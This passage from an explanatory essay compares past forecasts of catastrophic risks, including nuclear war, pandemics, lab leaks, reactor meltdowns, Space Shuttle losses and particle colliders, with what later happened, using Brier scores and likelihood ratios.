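| Metaculus: Russian weapons placed in Belarus | To end of 2022 | 35% | 0.12 | 0.43 |
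| Samotsvety: Russian use in Ukraine | One month from October 2022 | 5.3% | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Samotsvety: Russian use in Ukraine | One year from October 2022 | 16% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| RAND: Russian test or use | October 6 to November 6, 2022 | 7.7% | 0.006 | 0.08 |

The other four Metaculus medians, including one for a detonation in Ukraine, were 1% or less. The average Brier score across all eight questions is 0.017, and the Belarus question accounts for nine-tenths of it. That forecast also came closest to coming true. Russia announced the deployment in March 2023, and Belarus's president reported the first deliveries that June. The forecasters were right about the direction of Russian policy, but their score suffered because the deployment came after the question's deadline.

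These scores are excellent, but a forecaster who had said zero every time would have scored better. They also don't settle the disagreements within the groups. Samotsvety's seven forecasters gave probabilities from 0.5% to 42% for Russian nuclear use within a year. The year passed without it, which favors the lowest estimate over the highest by 1.7 to 1. An observer who had thought those two estimates equally likely to be right would now give the lowest a 63% chance.

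The autumn forecasters also assumed that the danger would pass. A monthly risk of 5.3% would have compounded to 48% over a year if it had continued, three times the yearly risk the same forecasters gave. In October, according to UnHerd (2022), individual forecasters at the Swift Centre gave between 5% and 20% for a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe by the end of April 2023. A follow-up, *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*, reports that the group had lowered its forecast to 4%, less than half its figure of three weeks earlier, because Russia seemed committed to fighting with conventional weapons.

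According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment study cites, American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew those troops in November 2022, so the condition was never met and nobody can score the forecast.

Figures also changed when others repeated them, as they had after Lugar's survey. In its October update, Samotsvety reported that Scoblic had given a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, but the 5% was for a conventional war within a year. The error raised Scoblic's implied monthly risk of a strike on London to 3.2%, nearly 50 times the correct figure.

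### The 2024 survey

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far. Respondents estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima.

| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of answers | Median per year |
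|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

To qualify, experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The researchers emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks; 171 people qualified and 110 finished the first questionnaire. Most worked in universities or think tanks, and very few came from Eastern Europe or East Asia. Unlike Lugar's respondents, they had to explain their answers. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires.

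The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters resembles the one in the 2022 tournament. Williams and colleagues looked for its source in four long-standing disputes, such as whether deterrence is fragile and whether a first strike would bring retaliation. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of them, so the gap may have more to do with how people turn similar beliefs into numbers than with a split between hawks and doves.

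Participants also had to guess the experts' median forecast, a version of the reciprocal scoring that Karger and Tetlock had proposed. Superforecasters guessed it better than the experts did. The experts who guessed worst had a median forecast of 25% for catastrophe, against 2% for those who guessed best. On the shorter-range questions, however, the experts who best predicted their colleagues' answers tended to be more worried, so the method did not clearly favor high or low forecasts.

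The forecasts can also be checked against each other, because every nuclear catastrophe has to begin with a detonation. The experts' median probability of a deliberate detonation (other than a test) by 2030 was 1%, and they thought one would quadruple the risk of catastrophe, from 5% to 20%. For an inadvertent detonation, the figures were 1.3% and a tripling. Multiplying these gives about a 0.4% chance of a catastrophe that begins with a detonation before 2030, and about 1.4% by 2045 at the same pace, far below the experts' direct estimate of 5%. The superforecasters' answers give 0.13%, far below their direct estimate of 1%. Multiplying medians is imprecise, and some participants may expect more danger after 2030. Still, people seem to give higher numbers when asked directly about a large nuclear war than when they estimate the steps leading to it.

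If no catastrophe has occurred by 2045, that outcome will have been only 1.04 times as likely under the superforecasters' 1% estimate as under the experts' 5%. The questions that resolve in 2030 will be a better test. Experts gave a 20% chance of fighting between India and Pakistan that kills more than 500 people in a year, and superforecasters gave 6.5%. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the medians were 25% and 19%. Superforecasters gave the higher estimate for Iran acquiring a nuclear weapon, at 30% against the experts' 25%.

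### Twenty orders of magnitude

The Carnegie Endowment study examined how a crisis might escalate once it was under way. In 2024 its researchers held three one-day workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, each with 12 to 14 forecasters, nuclear specialists and regional experts. Participants read four hypothetical crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. They then estimated the chance of escalation through five further steps: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

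For one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance that the crisis would end in an attack on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. One participant's figures implied a chance of about one in eleven. Another's implied that if the crisis occurred once every second, the wait for such an attack would be more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe. Participants' answers were unrelated to their area of expertise.

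The Carnegie Endowment researchers attribute the uncertainty to escalation itself and not to the method, which is only partly convincing because multiplying probabilities magnifies disagreement about each step. If one person gives each of five steps a 10% chance and another gives each 1%, their estimates for all five are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion, a hundred-thousandfold difference. Participants could add shortcuts that skipped steps but did not have to, and some struggled with conditional probability. The researchers put little weight on differences between the very smallest numbers. Estimates varied much less in the 2024 survey, where people gave the total directly.

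The disagreement about how a war would unfold is harder to explain away. Assuming a crisis ended in an attack on a US state, participants on average gave a 70% to 75% probability to the path they considered most likely. But in every scenario, different participants chose at least five different paths as the most likely, so most of them must have been overconfident.

The average estimates from the three workshops were much closer on nuclear alerts. They all implied that if an adversary alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40% to 45% chance it would do so before another 100 people had died. Governments have alerted their nuclear forces in several crises, so historians could compare this figure with the historical record.

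## Pandemic estimates from the 1976 swine flu to COVID-19 and after

Pandemics happen often enough to show that a forecast was too high or too low, whereas forecasters of nuclear war have had only years without one to learn from. The pandemic that began in 2020 killed more people than any outbreak of respiratory disease since 1918.

### The swine flu of 1976

In January 1976 influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and one recruit died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that four recruits, including the one who died, had caught a swine influenza virus related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected up to 500 recruits, but investigators found no person-to-person spread elsewhere. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a new health secretary, reconstructed what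 the government did next.

The CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on March 10. Most of them seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they did not argue over the figures at the meeting. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's leading influenza specialists, thought a pandemic very likely. A month earlier Kilbourne had written in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, which made the next one due in 1979. The advisers' doubts disappeared within five days, as officials passed the matter upward:

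| Date | Who | How they put the danger |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Most of the advisers, privately | 2% to 20% |
| March 13 | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memorandum | "A strong possibility" |
| March 15 | James Dickson, a senior health official, when the health secretary asked for the probability | "Unknown" |
| March 15 | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | An epidemic "will" come and kill a million Americans |

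Mathews had also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. *The Swine Flu Affair* suggests that some advisers may have had a separate low probability in mind for each. If each probability was 2%, the chance of a second 1918 was 1 in 2,500, and if each was 20%, it was 1 in 25.

A probability estimate might not have changed the decision to vaccinate. Mathews said afterwards that any probability above zero was enough, because no official could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had been only 2% or 5%. There was also an argument based on cost. The CDC expected mass vaccination to cost $134 million. Even a 1 in 2,500 chance of a million deaths amounts to 400 expected deaths, so if the vaccine prevented them all, the program would cost $335,000 per expected death prevented.

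A number would have been more useful in the summer, when the virus had still not reappeared. According to *Reflections*, the book's last chapter, President Ford had no grounds to reconsider because the assistant health secretary, Theodore Cooper, kept describing a pandemic as possible with a probability "unknown". If officials had started at 10% and thought a real pandemic strain had an 80% chance of reappearing by August, then by Bayes' theorem its absence would have lowered the risk to about 2%. Russell Alexander, an adviser, had asked in March what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered. Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give numbers. Some of the scientists did estimate the probabilities as a favor to a colleague who was writing a paper, but resented it.

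The government vaccinated more than 40 million people and suspended the program in December, after investigators linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. The epidemic never came. An adviser who had put its probability at 2% would have a Brier score of 0.0004, and one who had said 20% would have 0.04. If Kilbourne's "very likely" meant 80%, his score is 0.64. The 2% forecast implied a probability of no epidemic only 1.2 times as high as the 20% forecast did, but almost 5 times as high as the 80% forecast did. Kilbourne's eleven-year cycle did rather better, since a different influenza virus, the "Russian flu", spread around the world from 1977.

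### Bird flu, 2005 to 2008

At a meeting on pandemic influenza in November 2005, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from other fields about H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed many of the people it infected but rarely spread between people. Both groups estimated the chance that it would begin to spread efficiently from person to person within three years.

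| Group | Median | Per year | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 15% | 5.3% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Non-medical experts | 60% | 26% | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The forecast event did not happen by the end of 2008, and H5N1 still did not spread naturally through the air among humans when *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* came out in 2013. The 2008 outcome favors the medical experts by 2.1 to 1. Three years without the event could provide that much evidence only because the 60% forecast was so high.

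The medical experts' figure was high too. At the base rate of 4% a year, the chance of a pandemic from any influenza virus within three years is about 12%, and the medical experts gave 15% to H5N1 alone. They had reasons for a high estimate, since the virus was spreading among birds and was unusually lethal. But they had also chosen to attend a meeting about pandemic influenza, so they may have been more worried about it than other medical experts.

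Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006) reports that, if the virus did start to spread, the medical experts' median estimates were 20 million deaths worldwide at best and 180 million at worst. Multiplying these by 15% gives 1 to 9 million expected deaths a year. Fischhoff concluded that the danger was bigger than any other the country faced. The medical experts put the chance that the United States would have enough vaccine to stop a pandemic at less than 1%, while the others put it at 15%. As in Tetlock's surveys, the people who knew less about the subject gave answers closer to the middle.

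The next influenza pandemic began in 2009. It was mild, and it came from a swine virus.

### What the models gave for a pandemic like COVID-19

Economists and insurers prefer to ask how often a pandemic of a given size occurs, whichever strain causes it. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, described influenza with an exceedance function, r(s), which is the annual probability of a pandemic that kills more than s people in every 10,000. The average severity is the area under the curve:

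E(s) = ∫ r(s) ds, taken from zero to infinity.

They put this average at 0.98 deaths per 10,000 people a year, with 0.93 from severe pandemics and 0.05 from moderate ones. In a world of 7.3 billion people, that is about 720,000 deaths a year, although nearly all of them would occur in a few pandemic years.

Six influenza pandemics since the 1700s killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people at the 2017 population. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 1.1%. Fan and colleagues drew on models built for the insurance industry, which gave a repeat of 1918 a 0.5% to 1% chance each year and a death toll of 21 to 33 million in the modern world.

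COVID-19's place on this scale depends on whether one counts reported deaths or excess deaths. Governments reported about 7 million deaths, slightly more than the worst of the six pandemics would have caused in 2017, but many deaths went unreported. By the figures in *Global health 2050*, the world had 13% more deaths than expected between January 2020 and early May 2023. With roughly 58 million deaths in a normal year, that is about 25 million extra deaths, within the range that the insurance modelers expected from another 1918 pandemic. The probability published before COVID-19 for a pandemic of this size was therefore 0.5% to 1% a year, which compounds to 5% to 10% over a decade and 39% to 63% over a century.

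The pandemic's cause was less expected than its size. The models covered only influenza, and Fan and colleagues cited work that found influenza would probably cause most pandemic deaths. A model that covered every pathogen would have given a higher total.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, covered every disease for which they could find records. They listed 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, and for the 182 with known deaths and duration they calculated an intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They left out epidemics after 1945 when fitting the distribution of intensities because vaccines and drugs had changed how outbreaks end. They then combined this distribution with the number of epidemics in each year from 2000 to 2019.

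| Event | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Expected once in | Per year | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, reported deaths | 0.33 | 59 years | 1.7% | 82% |
| COVID-19 with no countermeasures | 2.63 | 209 years | 0.5% | 38% |
| 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years | 0.25% | 22% |

The best-known number from this work is 38%, which the paper's summary gives as the chance of living through a pandemic similar to COVID-19. But that figure was calculated for a hypothetical pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 was recorded to be. The same calculation using COVID-19's reported intensity gives 82%.

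With the 25 million excess deaths instead, the intensity is about 0.95 per 1,000, and interpolating between the first two rows gives one such pandemic in roughly 110 years, close to the insurance modelers' range of 100 to 200 years. (The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in 2023; the figures here are those of 2021.) The two approaches diverge for much worse events. In the tail of Fan and colleagues' fitted curve, a pandemic ten times as severe is about 20 times rarer, whereas for Marani and colleagues it is only about 5 times rarer. Hardly any past epidemics were that large, so there is too little data to tell which is right.

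Under either set of estimates, a pandemic like COVID-19 was unlikely in 2020 in particular but not unlikely within a lifetime. Its arrival is strong evidence only against estimates that made such pandemics almost impossible. An annual probability of 1% implies a 26% chance of at least one in the 30 years to 2020, while 0.01% implies a 0.3% chance, so the event favors the first estimate by nearly 90 to 1. It favors 1% over 0.5% by less than 2 to 1.

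### Seven orders of magnitude

These models extrapolate from the past, when hardly anyone could alter a virus deliberately. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, modified H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals virologists most often use to stand in for humans. Supporters thought the work would help the world prepare for natural mutations, but critics feared that a modified virus would escape.

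In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that risk by multiplying two probabilities:

- the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus, which they put at 0.2% per laboratory per year, from four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at American high-containment facilities;
- the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic, which they put at between 5% and 60%.

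The product is about 0.01% to 0.1% a year for each laboratory. Fouchier replied in 2015, using the same two steps to estimate less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Beard and colleagues found that the two estimates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Fouchier lowered both inputs. The infections in the American record involved bacteria and fungi, not viruses, and the Rotterdam laboratory had stricter containment than most of the places where those infections occurred. Its staff wore respirators and were vaccinated, and anyone exposed could be given antiviral drugs and quarantined, which would also make onward spread less likely.

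These are fair objections to applying an average rate to an unusually careful laboratory, but the record supports only a small part of the reduction. Even if one counts no relevant infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 0.15% a year at 95% confidence, not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Almost all of the reduction therefore comes from judgments about how well precautions work. Seven safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it ten-million-fold if they failed independently, but one careless or badly trained worker can defeat several at once. The assumption of independence is also the weakness in Mueller's 20 steps to a terrorist bomb.

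The higher estimate also has a weakness, because its second input assumes that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread well among people, and nobody can ethically test that.

Klotz (2019) counted at least fourteen organizations worldwide that had created bird flu viruses able to spread through the air. Each year, fourteen laboratories would together have a 0.14% to 1.4% chance of starting a pandemic at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, and a chance of less than one in two billion at Fouchier's rate.

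### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002, the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilization even odds of surviving this century, made a more specific, shorter-term forecast. Hennessy, in *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, quotes the original version, a $1,000 bet that "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people by 2020. The version on the Long Bets website required a million casualties from a single event within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, payable to charity.

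Rees and Pinker set out their reasons in a joint article, Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*. Rees argued that biotechnology needs only small-scale equipment with many legitimate uses, that no government can enforce rules on it worldwide, and that one disaster can wipe out many years of gradual progress. Pinker answered that very few people want senseless destruction and fewer still have the skill to engineer a virus. He added that the odds are against any specific kind of unprecedented extreme event, and that pessimists get more credit than they deserve because they sound responsible. Rees fervently hoped to lose, so the wager was partly a warning, and its terms are a poor guide to the probability he actually assigned.

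COVID-19 easily passed the casualty threshold in the bet between Rees and Pinker. The science writer Matt Ridley counted 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But the terms excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favored an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed at once to wait for better evidence.

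In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a rule from Metaculus under which Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Ridley, who favors that explanation, reported in December 2024 that none of the eleven had done so, and expected Pinker to win because of official inertia. By then, however, Rees thought that the odds had tilted toward a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the probability at 60%. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) explained that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, and that winning this one would not resolve the scientific question.

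So the rule can determine who pays without showing which forecast was better. A 2% forecast of Rees's event gets a Brier score of 0.0004 if the virus came from an animal and 0.96 if it came from a laboratory, while a 50% forecast gets 0.25 in either case.

### Current estimates of human-caused epidemics

Many newer forecasts don't require anyone to determine an outbreak's cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that in 2022, specialists and superforecasters both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, a total that includes natural outbreaks.

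In 2025 the institute published a separate study of what AI language models might add to biological risk. For the study, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The first column of figures gives their median estimates, and the other columns compound them over longer periods.

| Condition | Per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
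|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| Language models match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| The same, with safeguards on the models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |

Most of the specialists expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model reached it in April 2025, before the study came out. By the specialists' figures, the risk is therefore about 1.5% a year unless the safeguards are in place and work as well as they hoped. They estimated the fivefold increase when most of them thought such models were years away, and they might answer differently now.

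The baseline is also hard to check, because people disagree about how many such epidemics there have been. Many virologists think the Russian flu of 1977 came from a vaccine trial or a laboratory, since the virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. By common estimates, it killed several hundred thousand people. COVID-19 may be another case. The past 80 years have therefore had zero, one or two such epidemics, a rate of between 0 and 2.5% a year. If the true rate had been 0.3% a year throughout, the chance of at least one would have been 21%, and the chance of two or more about 2%. Anyone confident that people caused both therefore has reason to start well above the specialists' baseline.

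## Estimates for reactors, the Space Shuttle and physics experiments

Nobody yet knows which of the two estimates for flu laboratories is more accurate, because the accident would be rare even if the higher one were right. But power reactors and the Space Shuttle ran and failed often enough to test the estimates that engineers and managers had published.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts to estimate the chance of a reactor accident in which the cooling water escapes and both the emergency cooling and the containment building fail. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the estimate was around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

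Fifteen years later it paid about $4 million for a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the 60 people who worked on it for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk by counting accidents, because American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record rules out only rates above 1.5% per reactor-year at 95% confidence. The team instead calculated the probability from the failure rates of parts. It started with an event that could set off an accident, such as a broken pipe, and drew a branching diagram of what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. It then estimated the probability at each branch using fault trees, the method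 that Barrett and colleagues later applied to accidental war. For example, if a pipe broke once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then failed one time in 100, that path would melt a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Adding up all the paths gave about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The team estimated that its probabilities could be off by roughly a factor of five either way, which gives a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

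In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and were sure only that the range was too narrow. The original team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised the figure. It had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems, and this lowered the figure.

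Common causes can make backup systems much more likely to fail together. Suppose that two backup pumps each fail one time in 100. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood, both will fail about one time in 1,000.

One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established. The commission took the criticism seriously and said it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable, according to a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group. A report from the other side of the argument, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, agreed that the error range was too small but judged the study's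 mean estimate most likely 12 times too high.

Lewis and colleagues had also complained that regulators were neglecting one of the study's more useful findings, that small leaks, operating disturbances and human error accounted for much of the risk. Six months later, in March 1979, a combination of all three melted about half of a reactor's core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reviewers had also been unconvinced that earthquakes added as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team claimed. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted. The 1986 Chernobyl accident happened in a Soviet reactor of a type the study did not cover.

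The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. Dividing the number of meltdowns by reactor-years gives an observed rate, which depends on what one counts as a meltdown.

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| Melted cores, worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
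| The same, plus three partial melts in early designs | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 |
| Melted cores, United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |

The three partial melts happened at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. They damaged only a few fuel assemblies, so most people would leave them out.

The American row matches the study's subject best but is the weakest test, since one melt had a 22% chance at the study's own rate. Three accidents worldwide had an 8% chance. Five melted cores would have had only a 0.4% chance if they had been independent, but the three at Fukushima had a single cause. The true rate was therefore probably three to five times the study's central figure, at the edge of the range that the reviewers had called too narrow. That is a respectable result compared with the models of nuclear war, which differ by a factor of more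 than a thousand. The suggestion that the study had been far too pessimistic fits the evidence less well, since at a twelfth of the study's rate there was only a 2% chance of even one melt in the American record.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

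A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 25, but NASA managers did not base their estimate on such a count. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket, and that special care could bring it a little under 1 in 100. The shuttle had two solid rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials answered that the rockets in the count had carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They preferred engineering judgment to statistics, but their own engineers estimated the risk to be a thousand times higher than they did.

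Estimates of the main engines' chance of failure varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall center at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Management again put it at 1 in 100,000.

The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of 1 in 68 flights. With so few losses, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%, but the record is enough to distinguish between the estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. Because the engineers spoke to Feynman after the Challenger loss, one can object to counting it. Using only the 110 later flights and their single loss, the ratio is still more than 300 to 1, far higher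 than in any comparison of nuclear forecasts.

The engineers were right about the total risk, although they had not identified all its causes. Feynman's inquiry covered the solid rockets, the main engines and the computers, but nobody made a similar study of the external fuel tank or the orbiter. Columbia broke up because foam from the tank had hit the orbiter's wing. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle. The chance of no such loss was 64% based on the Marshall engineers' figure and between 7% and 26% based on the consultant's.

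The managers were also partly right about uncrewed rockets. Only one of the 270 solid rockets flown on shuttles failed, whereas a failure rate of 1 in 50 would imply about five. Some of the difference must come from the redesign after Challenger.

Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's solid rockets. In a test, a seal had failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the erosion, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning that nobody understood what was happening. Historians have a similar dispute about Cold War near misses, but in NASA's case the question was settled when a seal failed and Challenger was destroyed.

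### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Physicists have sometimes had to judge in advance whether an experiment could destroy the world. In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley on the design of the atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and burning the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe meanwhile calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. His result depended on theory because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

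Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the fuller argument in a 1946 report for the Los Alamos National Laboratory. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it. The main loss is radiation from electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. When the three physicists were unsure of a quantity, they deliberately chose the more dangerous value. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided with enough energy. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at its lowest, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, according to the abstract as transcribed in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* The physicists ended the report by calling further work highly desirable. Experimenters at Oak Ridge later measured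 the reaction and found it less likely than the three had assumed.

None of this produced a probability. The famous figure of "three in a million" comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was "slightly less". In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited this limit as the risk the scientists had found. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

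Even Buck's version is doubtful. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe replied to Dudley that there had never been any such probability because ignition was "simply impossible". He had been more cautious soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

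Bethe's objection is sound as physics. A bomb of a given size will either ignite the air or it won't, so repeating the test adds no new chance of catastrophe. But before the first test, in July 1945, someone who had not checked the calculation could still reasonably ask how likely it was to contain a mistake.

### Bounds for particle colliders

The same question returned when physicists built machines to smash atomic nuclei and protons together at very high energies, first the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State and then the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics feared three kinds of disaster:

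- a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, in a bubble that would expand at the speed of light;
- it might create a "strangelet", a clump of an exotic form of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself;
- it might create a black hole that swallows the earth.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reviews the main attempts to put an upper limit on the risks from particle colliders. Most start from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking the moon, the stars and each other for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can give them. If such collisions were dangerous, astronomers should see the damage. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues calculated how many strangelets cosmic rays would produce in open space, how many of these would end up inside new stars, and how many stars would then explode. They compared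 the result with the observed number of exploding stars and concluded that the risk from RHIC was less than 2 in a billion per year.

The laboratory's own safety review, by Robert Jaffe and colleagues, relied mainly on theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets were impossible. It also used astronomical evidence to set upper limits on the risk, the weakest of which was about 1 in 100,000 for the whole experiment. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that part of the cosmic-ray argument ignored survivorship bias, since observers can only live on planets that haven't been destroyed. They used the earth's age instead. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the earth formed rather late. They put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year.

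These numbers are upper limits, all consistent with a risk of zero, and the people who calculated them mostly thought the risk was zero. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that some of them had nevertheless presented a small limit as sufficient reassurance. Dar's limit of 2 in a billion a year becomes 2 in 100 million over ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The weakest limit from Jaffe's group allows 60,000. Kent calculated that to be consistent with the rules on radiation hazards, a laboratory would need to show a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if it ignored future generations. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit is a thousand times higher. By Kent's standard, the astronomical limits could not justify running the colliders without support from theory, though this doesn't show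 that the colliders were dangerous.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord and colleagues went further than Kent and argued that nobody should take a very small calculated risk at face value, however good the calculation looks. A physicist who reports a risk of one in a billion has shown that the risk is one in a billion if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is then

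P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose that the calculated risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, that the argument behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the calculated risk were 10%, the same chance of a flaw would hardly change the total.

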